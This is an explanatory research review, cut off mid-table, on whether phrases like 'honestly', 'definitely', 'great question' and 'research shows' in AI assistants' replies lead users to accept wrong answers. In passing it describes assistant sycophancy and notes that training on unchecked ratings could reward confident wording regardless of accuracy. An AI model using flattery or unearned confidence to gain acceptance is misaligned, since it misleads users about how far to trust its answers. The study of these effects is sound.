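# Do credibility-signaling phrases in AI assistants' replies make users over-rely on them?

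## The phrases in question and what counts as over-relying

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude sometimes give wrong answers, which usually read as smoothly as right ones. Many of their replies also contain credibility-signaling phrases, which invite belief without giving a reason or evidence for it. Examples are "honestly", "I'm certain", "great question" and "research shows". The worry is that a user who would have caught a wrong answer in plain wording will accept the same answer when it includes such a phrase.

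Suppose a user asks which South American country has the greatest diversity of plants after Brazil, a question that Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, put to people in an experiment. The correct answer is Colombia. An assistant that wrongly names Venezuela could word the mistake in any of these ways:

| Wording | Reply |
|---|---|
| Plain | It's Venezuela. |
| With a sincerity marker | Honestly, it's Venezuela. |
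| With a confidence marker | It's definitely Venezuela. |
| With warm wording | Great question! 🌿 It's Venezuela. Happy to tell you more! |
| With an authority phrase | Research shows that it's Venezuela. |

Every version makes the same false claim, and no version helps the user to check it.

Sincerity markers, such as "honestly", "genuinely" and "I'll be honest", present the speaker as candid. Among people, they do more than boost a claim. In *To Be Honest*, Edwards and Fasulo (2006) found that speakers in domestic telephone calls and police interrogations put them before personal assessments and unwelcome answers, such as an admission that they cannot answer. The phrase presents what follows as the speaker's independent view when the listener might expect politeness or some other motive to shape the reply. That makes "I'll be honest, this is weak" a borderline case when an assistant writes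 it about a user's essay, because the phrase claims candour but also softens the criticism by warning the user that it is coming. "Honestly, it's Venezuela" is a clearer case because there is no bad news to soften.

Confidence markers express high certainty, and hedges ("I'm not sure, but", "it may be") express doubt. In *REL-A.I*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took expressions that nine publicly deployed language models often produce and sorted them into strengtheners such as "Undoubtedly it's", weakeners such as "It could be", and a group in between, which includes "I believe it's" and "Likely it's". The line between confidence markers and hedges is blurred, since "I believe it's Venezuela" is firmer than "it could be Venezuela" but still expresses some doubt. Plain statements also convey confidence. Zhou and colleagues left them out of their experiments because earlier work had found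 that people rarely override them, so a plain reply can serve as a baseline for comparison but is hardly neutral.

Warm wording means greetings, praise, emojis and expressions of care that can be deleted from a reply without changing the answer. Agreement with the user is harder to classify. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) sorts humanlike wording in 395 cases of AI output into 19 types. It includes a reply from Google's Gemini that begins "Absolutely! You've hit the nail on the head." That is warmth if the user was right, but sycophancy if the user was wrong. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, so the fault is then in the content. The taxonomy does not draw hard boundaries between its types, and one piece of text can belong to several.

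An authority phrase invokes outside support without necessarily giving a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, draw the distinction with an invented reply about a deadline: "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday." The wording suggests authority, but without a link to the notice, the reply gives the user nothing to inspect. In the chat logs they analysed, wording of this broad kind appeared in 31.9% of the relevant replies and a written-out web address in 1.33%. A user can at least search for a named agency's notice, whereas "research shows" identifies no source. Even a linked page may not support the claim.

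### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Trust is a user's attitude towards the assistant, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is acting on the assistant's answer, and an observer can see it happen. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people who made decisions with AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on the right advice. Someone may rate a system highly because it tends to agree with them, or rate it poorly and use it anyway.

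Users' trust in AI does not always match their reliance on it. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that sets the claims in an AI answer about scholarly papers against the evidence for them. Its 26 participants reported less trust in the language model than with an ordinary interface, but their reliance did not change significantly. (With so few people, the study could easily have missed a small change in reliance.) The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) relied heavily on AI even though they gave reasons for distrusting it, including invented facts and weak mathematics. So an experiment that found "honestly" makes an assistant seem more trustworthy would not show whether users accept more of its mistakes.

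*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sets out several measures of reliance. The simplest is whether the user accepts or rejects the AI's answer. If users commit to their own answer before they see the AI's, researchers can count how often they switch. For numerical questions, they can compute the weight of advice, which is how far the user moves towards the AI's figure. For example, someone who first guesses 100, sees the AI say 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5. None of these measures shows whether the advice was good. To account for that, researchers have to look at right and wrong answers separately, which gives four possible outcomes.

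| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Assistant is wrong | Over-reliance | Error caught |

Over-reliance is accepting the assistant's answer when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. One mistake can do more harm than the other. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) points out that a community health worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on training, supervisors and colleagues, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give a patient the wrong dose.

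Some researchers want a stricter count. A user who already believed, wrongly, that the answer was Venezuela and then accepts "It's definitely Venezuela" is counted as over-relying, although the assistant changed nothing. Ten of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review therefore use measures that include only cases where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. These measures exclude coincidental agreement, but they require users to write down an answer before they see the assistant's, which few people do in ordinary use. The problem is less serious when comparing wordings. If a study assigns wordings at random, users with the same mistaken belief will be about equally common in every group, so they make a phrase's effect harder to detect but do not create a false one.

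A rise in agreement is not by itself a sign of over-reliance. Two users could each ask 100 questions of an assistant that is right on 80 of them, and each accept 80 answers. Their agreement rates would be identical even if one accepted exactly the 80 right answers and the other accepted four in five answers regardless of whether they were right, for a total of 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Similarly, if a phrase raises agreement from 80% to 85%, the extra acceptances may be mostly right answers that users previously rejected without good reason.

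Even the share of wrong answers that people accept can be hard to interpret. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a contradiction in how researchers interpret it. Teams of a person and an AI often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person relied on it too little. Yet in several such studies, researchers traced most of the losses to people accepting the AI's errors, which is usually defined as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues resolve this by asking how often a rational decision-maker with the same information would side with the AI when the two disagree. They define over-reliance as siding with the AI more often than that. They then separate the performance lost by following the AI too often or too seldom from the performance lost by following it on the wrong occasions.

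Their objection has merit. If an assistant is right 95% of the time and a user cannot check its answers, the user does best to accept all of them, including the wrong ones. The over-reliance cell records the outcome for a single answer and doesn't show whether the user's policy was sound, so wording that leads to more such outcomes may or may not leave users worse off overall.

### Discrimination and acceptance threshold

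A phrase might change two things: how well users tell right answers from wrong ones, and how readily they accept any answer. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, can measure the two separately, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies it to AI advice. Let H be the share of right answers that users accept, and F the share of wrong answers that they accept. F is the rate of over-reliance, and 1 − H is the rate of under-reliance.

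The theory assumes that each answer strikes the user as more or less plausible. Right answers seem more plausible on average, though many wrong ones seem plausible too. When answers are plotted by plausibility, the right ones form one bell curve and the wrong ones form another of the same width, overlapping the first and slightly to its left. The user accepts every answer above some cut-off. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains that this distance is measured in standard deviations, the usual measure of a bell curve's spread, and that at d′ = 0 the observer cannot tell the two kinds of answer apart. The acceptance threshold, written c, is the position of the cut-off, measured from the midpoint between the peaks.

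Nobody can see these curves directly, but H and F are enough to recover them. The function z turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point, in standard deviations from the middle, that has the share p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.5) = 0. About 84% lies below a point one standard deviation above the middle, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. Now put the midpoint between the two peaks at zero. Right answers peak at d′/2 and wrong answers at −d′/2. The share of right answers above the cut-off depends only on how far the cut-off lies below their peak, so z(H) = d′/2 − c, and by the same reasoning z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the discrimination, and adding them gives the threshold:

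d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A negative c means that the user leans towards accepting, and a positive c means that the user leans towards rejecting. The sign can differ between studies, depending on what they label a "hit". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), for instance, treats catching an error as the hit, which reverses the sign of c but leaves d′ unchanged. Shares of 0 and 1 make z infinite, and they are common when each person sees only a few wrong answers. The usual correction adds half an acceptance to the count and one to the number of answers, so someone who accepts three wrong answers out of three scores 3.5/4, or 0.875.

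Suppose adding a certain phrase to every reply raises H from 0.85 to 0.90 and F from 0.60 to 0.68.

| | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.64 | −0.87 |
| Per 100 answers, 80 of them right: right ones accepted | 68 | 72 |
| Per 100 answers, 80 of them right: wrong ones accepted | 12 | 13.6 |
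| Per 100 answers, 50 of them right: right ones accepted | 42.5 | 45 |
| Per 100 answers, 50 of them right: wrong ones accepted | 30 | 34 |

Users' discrimination between right and wrong answers barely changes, but their threshold for accepting an answer drops, so they accept more of both. Whether that hurts them depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right on 80 answers in 100, users accept 4 more right answers and 1.6 more wrong ones, and the number they handle correctly (right ones accepted plus wrong ones rejected) rises from 76 to 78.4. If it is right on only 50, they accept 2.5 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones, and the number handled correctly falls from 62.5 to 61. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the phrase helps users when the assistant's accuracy is above about 62% and hurts them when it is below. The over-reliance rate, F, rises by eight percentage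 points whatever the accuracy, so reporting only F would make the phrase look equally harmful with a good assistant and a poor one.

Weighting the two kinds of error equally is a choice. At 80% accuracy, the phrase leads users to accept 4 more right answers and 1.6 more wrong ones, so it does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than two and a half times as bad as rejecting a right one. That is surely not the case for a question about plant diversity, but it may well be for a drug dose.

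*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the general rule for the best threshold, and describes over-reliance as "a criterion too lenient for the stakes". Rearranged for the measures used here, the rule reads:

best c = (1/d′) × ln[(share wrong × cost of accepting a wrong answer) / (share right × cost of rejecting a right answer)]

In the example, d′ is about 0.8. If 80% of answers are right and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, the best threshold is about −1.7. Users started far above that, so the phrase helps by moving them toward it. If half the answers are right and the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold is 0, and the phrase moves users further from it. The best threshold is also 0 if 80% of answers are right but accepting a wrong one is four times as bad as rejecting a right one.

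Real users can rely on AI advice too little as well as too much. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. When people's first judgment differed from the AI's, they adopted its advice in 34% of cases when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those rates correspond to a threshold of about +0.6, which indicates reluctance to take the advice, although the AI was right in 77% of cases overall. The figures cover only disagreements and mostly concern systems that give a verdict or a probability rather than converse, so they can't be compared directly with H and F as defined above. They do show that people who receive AI advice are not always too ready to take it.

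A phrase could instead lower d′. It might discourage users from looking closely, for example, so that right and wrong answers seemed more alike. Users would then do worse at any level of accuracy, unless their threshold also shifted in a way that compensated. A phrase could also raise d′ if assistants used it mostly when they were right.

### What a test of the phrase must hold fixed

An experiment can attribute an effect to a phrase only if it keeps the rest of the content identical, because features of wording often occur together. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, give the example of AI-written texts that contain both factual errors and inflammatory language. A simple comparison with accurate texts would measure readers' reactions to some mixture of the two. They define the isolated effect of a feature as its effect when the rest of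 the text follows the same pattern with and without it. Statistical adjustment can approximate this effect for existing texts, but the estimate will be wrong if the adjustment leaves out something relevant. An experimenter who writes the replies can instead add "honestly" to one of two identical copies.

Users must also be randomly assigned to the copy they see. Chat logs cannot meet this condition, however many there are, because an assistant may write "definitely" mostly on easy questions, where users would have had few doubts anyway. Biswas and Lin examined 489,283 logged pairs of an assistant's reply and the user's next message, and sorted the relevant messages into accepting, checking and challenging. They counted carrying on without a visible objection as accepting, but a user who carries on may have looked the answer up elsewhere, or may never act on it. An experiment should record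 the user's decision, such as the option they finally pick after any checking, rather than a rating of how credible the reply seemed.

Finally, users must see both right and wrong answers, and must be able to tell them apart at least some of the time. Without right answers, we can't calculate H, so we can't distinguish a lower threshold from poorer discrimination. Zhou and colleagues had participants play a trivia game in which they saw the question and only the opening of the AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", with the answer hidden. Participants then chose between relying on the AI and looking up the answer themselves later. This design isolates the wording well and records what participants chose to do. But they couldn't catch errors in answers they couldn't see, so it measures readiness to accept answers and not discrimination.

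Yazan and colleagues come closer to meeting all the conditions. They randomly assigned 199 people to a neutral or a warm chatbot and gave each person six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot's first answer was right on three questions and wrong on the other three. A model rewrote the neutral answers in a warm style while keeping the facts the same, and the researchers recorded which option each person chose. Participants could search the web or ask the chatbot more questions, as they would at home, but this meant that its later replies could differ in more than tone. The bigger limitation is that every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", contained emojis and emotional words, and closed with an offer to explore the topic further, so any of these features could cause a difference between the groups. To isolate the effect of the praise, the experiment would need a third group that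 received the neutral answers with only "Amazing question!" added.

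## Why people believe a phrase that costs nothing to say

People respond to phrases like "trust me" even though liars can say them as easily as honest speakers can. The words therefore seem to give listeners no way to tell the two apart. In *Digital Communication and Swift Trust*, by Babutsidze, Hanaki and Zylbersztejn, one person sent another a message before the second decided whether to trust the first. A promise to act trustworthily raised trust whether the message was plain text, audio or video.

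### When costless words carry information

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and isn't bound by it. The founding analysis is Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a speaker who knows more than the listener sends a message, and the listener then makes a decision that affects them both. If their interests match exactly, the speaker can reveal everything. The further apart their interests are, the vaguer a message must be for a sensible listener to believe it, and if they are far enough apart, the listener learns nothing from the message.

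Suppose half of all advisers know the subject and are right 90% of the time, while the other half guess and are right 40% of the time. The listener can't tell them apart. The listener gains 10 points by accepting a right answer and loses 10 by accepting a wrong one. Looking the answer up is always worth 4 points, after subtracting the effort.

| What the listener knows about the adviser | Chance that the answer is right | Average value of accepting it | Value of looking it up |
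|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser knows the subject | 90% | 8 | 4 |
| The adviser is guessing | 40% | −2 | 4 |
| Nothing | 65% | 3 | 4 |

A phrase that anyone can say can still be informative if advisers want the listener to do well. Advisers who know the subject can say "I'm certain", and those who are guessing can say "I'm not sure". The listener accepts the first kind of answer and looks up the second, scoring an average of 6 points. No adviser has a reason to switch phrases, because a guesser who said "I'm certain" would lower the listener's score from 4 points to −2, and a knowledgeable adviser who said "I'm not sure" would lower it from 8 to 4.

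If advisers earn a commission whenever the listener accepts their answer, those who are guessing will say "I'm certain" too. A listener who realises this will ignore the phrase, look everything up and score 4 points. A listener who still believes the phrase will accept every answer, be wrong 35% of the time and score 3 points on average.

A listener can ignore the phrase and still accept the answer. If 80% of advisers knew their subject, an unknown adviser would be right 80% of the time and accepting the answer would be worth 6 points. The listener should then accept every answer, whatever phrase comes with it.

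A costly signal can remain informative even when the sender's and receiver's interests conflict, because bluffers can't produce it. The usual example is the peacock's tail, which the University of Bath's *Why evolution made us overconfident* describes as a burden that only the healthiest birds can carry. A manufacturer's guarantee works similarly, since it is cheap to offer on a reliable washing machine but ruinously expensive on a bad one.

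Speakers have a reason not to overstate their confidence if they lose something when they are wrong. Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that, among people, a speaker who sounds sure stands to lose more if the message proves unreliable, which gives listeners a reason to accept it. Suppose the adviser on commission earns 1 unit for each accepted answer but loses 5 whenever an "I'm certain" turns out to be wrong. Using the phrase then costs a guesser, who is wrong 60% of the time, 3 units on average, which is more than the commission. It costs a knowledgeable adviser only half a unit. Guessers therefore stop using the phrase, and listeners can believe it again.

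### Why listeners respond anyway

People don't work through such calculations in conversation. They may respond to confidence as they do because it is often a good guide. Wixted and Wells (2017) conclude that when the police test a witness's memory properly, identifications made with high initial confidence are surprisingly accurate. In an experiment with pairs of people in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, those with strong evidence suggested an answer first almost three times as often as those with weak evidence. But going first was also persuasive when the speaker's evidence was weak. The results were similar face to face and through a computer, which suggests that listeners judge confidence mainly from words and timing rather than faces or tone of voice.

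Price and Stone (2004) used the term "confidence heuristic" for people's assumption that a more confident adviser knows more. Their participants compared two financial advisers who predicted whether stocks would rise. Both advisers always predicted the same direction and were right 18 of 24 times, but one stated probabilities 15 percentage points more extreme, such as 80% where the other said 65%. Most participants preferred the extreme adviser, and Evans, Stavrova and Rosenbusch (2020), in *Expressions of doubt and trust in online user reviews*, attribute this to participants assuming that the adviser knew more. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, offer another explanation. When a stock does rise, a forecast of 80% looks closer to the truth than one of 65%, so someone who judged each forecast separately would find the extreme adviser more accurate most of the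 time.

The heuristic may also be less crude than its name suggests. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argue that people presume a speaker's confidence to be a valid cue only until they get evidence about that speaker's calibration. A stranger who sounds sure therefore starts with an advantage. The ability to judge calibration seems to develop later than the use of confidence itself. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge a speaker, but only adults used the match between the two. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* concludes that following confident people may be justified when they share one's goals, but leaves one vulnerable to people who fake confidence. In *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving*, advisers used their stated confidence strategically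 to persuade.

Petty and Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model covers more kinds of phrase than the confidence heuristic, which does not explain why praise or a claim of candour would make an answer more believable. The model describes two routes to persuasion. On the central route, people weigh the arguments, and any change of mind tends to last. They take this route when they have both the motivation and the ability to think the matter through. On the peripheral route, they respond to surface cues, such as an attractive source or a confident tone, and the change is shorter-lived. A credibility-signaling phrase contains no argument, so it should work mainly on users who are in a hurry, uninterested or unable to judge the answer. In the model, a cue can also affect how much people think. A phrase that acts as a simple cue would lower users' threshold for accepting an answer, while one that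 discouraged scrutiny could also make them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

In Fiske and colleagues' stereotype content model, people judge others on warmth, which is roughly whether they mean well, and on competence, which is whether they can act on their intentions. Praise and emojis would signal warmth, and "definitely" would signal competence. Warmth may influence trust more, although competence ought to matter more for a factual question, since a well-meaning adviser can still be ignorant. *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) cites earlier work in which an AI's perceived warmth influenced trust more than its perceived competence did.

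### Why an assurance can raise doubt

Other accounts predict that the same phrases will backfire. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 that listeners expect speakers to try to say what is true and to say nothing without adequate evidence (the maxim of Quality). They also expect speakers to say as much as the conversation requires and no more (the maxim of Quantity). A listener who already assumes that a reply is sincere gains nothing from "honestly", so the word seems to break the second maxim. The listener then looks for a reason, such as that the speaker isn't always honest or expects disbelief. Grice discussed a similar case, in which someone wants to know whether a thing is true and is told that it is, that this is certain, and what the evidence is. He suggested that if the extra assurance seems unintended, it may make the listener doubt that the speaker is so certain. However,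 people often find an innocent reason, such as that the answer is unwelcome, as Edwards and Fasulo found with answers that followed "honestly" in telephone calls.

According to Friestad and Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), people learn over a lifetime how salespeople, advertisers and others try to influence them, and a phrase changes meaning once they recognise it as a tactic. "Great question!" may be pleasant the first time, but a user who has read it at the top of forty replies may come to see it as flattery. On this account, the effect of a phrase depends on whether users suspect a motive and how often they have seen it.

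Motive clearly matters with human advisers. Evans and colleagues describe an experiment by Van de Calseyde, Keren and Zeelenberg (2014) in which two mechanics said they could fix a car, but one answered quickly and the other paused first. Participants always thought the slower mechanic had more doubts. They preferred the faster one when both businesses were financially secure, but the slower one when both were near bankruptcy, because hesitation then looked like honesty. Evans and colleagues found a similar pattern in online reviews, where readers worry about fakes. Across 5.9 million Yelp reviews, those that expressed more doubt received more "useful" votes. In an experiment, 660 participants thought reviews that expressed doubt were more likely to come from real customers. The effect was stronger for positive reviews, which readers have more reason to suspect. The Yelp result is only a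 correlation, and the experiment measured trust in the reviews' authenticity, not reliance on them.

Whether a hedge makes a speaker less credible may also depend on whether it expresses doubt about the advice or about the world. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), whose work Evans and colleagues summarise, found that participants disliked advisers who said they were unsure of their own advice, but did not necessarily mind those who gave an uncertain forecast, such as a temperature between 10 and 30 degrees.

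### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

If confidence works as a commitment, a confident speaker should lose more credibility than a hesitant one after a mistake. Several experiments have found this. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie, 2007) reports two on courtroom testimony, and *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes them in more detail. In the first, 48 students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt, but when the witness had been wrong about when a thief left the room, they found the sure one less credible. In the second, 103 people at first believed the more confident of two witnesses to a car accident. After learning that both had been wrong about what they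 were doing earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible.

Vullioud and colleagues tested whether confidence in particular causes this loss of trust. Participants who received the same advice from a confident and an unconfident sender tended to follow the confident one. When the advice proved misguided, they trusted the unconfident sender more. In further experiments, some participants followed a sender because of the sender's competence instead, and their trust fell less when the advice failed. This fits the idea that sounding sure is a kind of pledge that the advice is right, whereas people can still consider a sender competent after an occasional mistake.

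Listeners also consider whether a speaker's confidence was justified. Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, asked 108 people to choose between two witnesses to a car accident, only one of whom was confident about who the passenger was. At first, 63% believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had named the wrong man, only 22% did. The figure returned to 63% when participants learned that the passenger had an identical twin, which made the mistake understandable. A second experiment, with 109 people, found that unjustified confidence reduced a witness's credibility even when the claim was true. Both witnesses were right, and 74% of participants believed the confident one, but this fell to 49% when camera footage showed that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face.

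In all these experiments, participants learned about the mistake without having to give anything up. Sah and colleagues varied this. They asked 377 people, mostly students, to estimate strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with a chance to win a prize for accuracy. For each of five photographs, participants made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate, and could then revise their own. The adviser was either right all five times or wrong all five times, and stated a confidence averaging either 95% or 30%. One group learned after each answer how accurate the adviser had been, one never learned, and one could find out by giving up a lottery ticket. The table shows the average weight of advice, where 1 means fully adopting the adviser's estimate.

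| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | No |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | Yes |
| For one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | Yes |

Without feedback, participants followed the confident adviser almost completely, whether or not the adviser was right. Stated confidence also reduced checking. Among participants who could buy feedback, 35% of those with a confident adviser bought it at least once, compared with 53% of those with an unconfident adviser. This group followed the confident adviser further but did not rate that adviser as significantly more credible, so reliance again differed from reported trust.

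The experiment has two limits as evidence about phrases. First, the advisers stated their confidence as percentages, and 95% is far from 30%. Second, no adviser gave an estimate without a confidence level, so the results don't show whether high confidence raised acceptance or low confidence reduced it. For words like "definitely", which a developer could delete, only the effect of high confidence matters.

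Feedback hurts a speaker's credibility only if it contradicts something the speaker claimed. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a paid task. The candidates expressed their confidence in words in one condition, and through posture and voice in the other. Before seeing any results, 68% chose the confident candidate in the verbal condition and 69% in the nonverbal one. After learning that both candidates had scored below average on a practice round, only 40% chose the one who had claimed to be better than most people, but 67% still chose the one who had only looked and sounded confident.

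Tenney and colleagues explain this by plausible deniability: a confident posture doesn't commit anyone to a particular claim. In another experiment, they showed all participants the same kind of confident behaviour, but told some that the candidate was doing the relevant task and others that he was doing an unrelated one. After the poor scores, 47% of the first group and 63% of the second still chose the confident candidate. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, found a similar pattern in language, with people more willing to trust a speaker who had implied a falsehood than one who had stated it.

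Warm wording and sincerity markers may keep their appeal even among users who discover errors, because a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show that these phrases were false. A user who learns that the answer is Colombia knows that "It's definitely Venezuela" was false. But a factual error doesn't refute "Great question!", and "honestly" is a claim of candour, which is compatible with an innocent mistake.

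### Whether reputation can restrain an assistant

Fear of losing credibility can keep people's confident talk roughly honest, but only if listeners discover mistakes. In the commission example, a guesser lost 5 units every time an "I'm certain" was wrong. If listeners discover only a share q of the mistakes, the guesser loses an average of 3q units each time they use the phrase, and bluffing becomes profitable again once q falls below one third.

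How often users discover an assistant's mistakes depends on the task. They notice at once when code fails to run, but someone who asks about plant diversity out of curiosity may believe the wrong answer, Venezuela, for years. Most users could look the answer up with some effort, so they most resemble the group in Sah and colleagues' experiment that had to pay for feedback. In that group, confidence discouraged checking.

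Listeners must also connect the mistakes they find with the way the speaker uses a phrase, and one user sees too few answers to do this. Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time when it writes "definitely". A user who checks ten such answers has about a 35% chance of finding no mistakes, and could easily confuse this assistant with a more accurate one. Users also talk to the assistant separately, so what one of them learns doesn't automatically reach the rest. But because the same system answers everyone, researchers can ask it thousands of questions and measure how often "definitely" accompanies a right answer, which they can't do with a courtroom witness. An assistant's calibration is therefore easier to establish than a person's, although few users will see the figures, and the next model may use the word differently.

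Finally, the speaker must respond to the threat, and people do. In an experiment reported in *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020), leaders protected their credibility by holding back potentially profitable advice to invest. But reputation is an imperfect safeguard. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows mathematically that experts who want to look accurate typically don't want to report everything truthfully, and can credibly convey only part of what they know. For example, a forecaster who privately doubts a popular prediction may repeat it anyway, because it will probably turn out to be right.

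An assistant's wording comes from its training, so disappointing a user in one conversation doesn't change how it uses "definitely" in the next, unless developers train on such cases. The effect of training depends on what developers reward. People who rate replies without checking them are in the same position as Sah and colleagues' participants who got no feedback, and training on their ratings could favour confident wording whether or not the answers were right. If developers instead score replies against known answers and penalise confident mistakes most heavily, the penalty plays the role that damage to reputation plays for people.

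Human assurances can also bind the person who gives them. Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2015), in *Coordination with Communication under Oath*, asked players to sign a truth-telling oath before they exchanged messages in a coordination game. The messages became more truthful and recipients trusted them more, so the extra trust had some basis. An assistant's "honestly" would justify extra trust only if the answers that follow it were more accurate than others, which would have to be measured.

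### What each account predicts for each phrase

The accounts give different predictions about which phrases make users more or less likely to accept an answer. The table compares each phrase with plain wording for users who don't know whether the answer is right.

| Account | Sincerity marker | Confidence marker | Warm wording | Authority phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk with a rational listener | No effect unless it tracks accuracy | No effect unless it tracks accuracy | No effect | No effect unless it tracks accuracy |
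| Two routes to persuasion | More acceptance, mainly by inattentive users | The same | The same | The same |
| Confidence heuristic | More acceptance only if it sounds sure | More acceptance | No effect | More acceptance if it sounds sure |
| Warmth and competence | Seems well-meaning, so more trust | Seems competent, so more acceptance | Seems well-meaning, so more trust | Seems competent, so more acceptance |
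| Persuasion knowledge and Grice | Less acceptance if it seems needless | Less acceptance if users suspect a motive | Less acceptance if it seems like flattery | Less acceptance if it seems like a tactic |
| Confidence as commitment | Small gain, small loss after an error | Large gain, large loss after an error | No effect | Gain and loss both smaller if the blame falls on the source |

The entry for authority phrases in the last row follows from the idea in *The effect of source claims on statement believability and speaker accountability* that a speaker who commits to a claim is betting that it is true. Someone who says "research shows" may be placing part of that bet on the researchers' behalf.

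Confidence markers are the hardest to use for telling the accounts apart, because most of the accounts predict that these markers increase acceptance. An experiment would have to show users some of the assistant's errors and then measure whether acceptance fell below the level for plain wording, as the commitment account predicts. The accounts disagree more about warm wording. In *Personalized to Persuade*, a warm tone on its own made an assistant less persuasive without detectably changing reliance. The accounts disagree most about sincerity markers, because "honestly" could reassure one user and make another suspicious. If both reactions are common, they could cancel out in the average, and reporting only the average would make it look as if users ignore the word.

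## Sincerity markers such as "honestly" and "I'll be honest"

Whether "honestly" reassures users or puts them on guard probably depends on what follows it. When people talk to each other, it usually comes before something awkward. Edwards and Fasulo studied unwelcome answers in which speakers excused themselves by describing what they knew, thought or preferred. When "to be honest" came before an opinion, the listener was still free to offer a different one.

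### What the phrases do in conversation

Sincerity markers have at least three uses, shown here with invented examples.

| Use | Between people | From an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Marking a contrast with what the listener expects | "To be honest, I preferred the cheap one." | "Honestly, the free version does everything you need." |
| Preparing the listener for bad news | "I'll be honest, the engine is finished." | "I'll be honest, this essay is weak." |
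| Intensifying | "Honestly, that was the best soup of my life." | "That's honestly a fascinating question." |

Loughborough University's *Everybody has to lie* (2019) lists "to be honest" alongside "I'm afraid" and "I'm sorry" as phrases that soften a message. The best counts are for a similar phrase, "I'm not going to lie". In *Not gonna lie, that's a real bummer*, Benker (2025) collected examples of it and its variants from American speech, print, films and television between 1990 and 2019. In 842 of them, the speaker was commenting on a statement rather than talking about actual lying. About 56% of these accompanied a confession, such as a basketball coach's admission that he had been supporting Tennessee. Most of the others accompanied warnings, bad news, criticism or boasts. Benker found only 20 in which nothing threatened the speaker's or the listener's self-image. That figure probably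 understates how often people use the phrase merely for emphasis, because the category of threats is so broad that it includes even advice and compliments.

Emphasis is also hard to tell apart from the other uses. Benker discusses a German speaker who said that, to be honest, they were happy their first jump had gone so well. Earlier researchers took this as a plain affirmation of something unexpected, but Benker thinks the speaker may have been softening a boast.

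A listener who knows these habits can infer from the phrase that the statement is probably unwelcome or surprising, but not that it is true. "Honestly, it's Venezuela" suggests that the assistant had some reason to say something else, perhaps because most people get the question wrong or because the user was hoping for another answer. If there was no such reason, the phrase falsely suggests that the assistant resisted the easy answer.

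### Reviewers who soften their criticism

The main experimental evidence that such phrases benefit a speaker comes from *We'll Be Honest, This Won't Be the Best Article You'll Ever Read* (Hamilton, Vohs and McGill, 2014). In five experiments, people read a review or a friend's comments that mentioned a product's flaw. The two versions mentioned the same flaw, but only one put a softening phrase before it.

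The table shows how much the phrase raised ratings of the speaker. Each effect size is the difference between the two average ratings divided by the standard deviation, calculated from the figures in the paper. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 a large one.

| Experiment | Participants | Product | Phrase before the flaw | Effect on credibility | Effect on likability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
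| 1 | 259 adults on a US campus | Car | "God bless it" or "bless its heart" | 0.3 | 0.6 |
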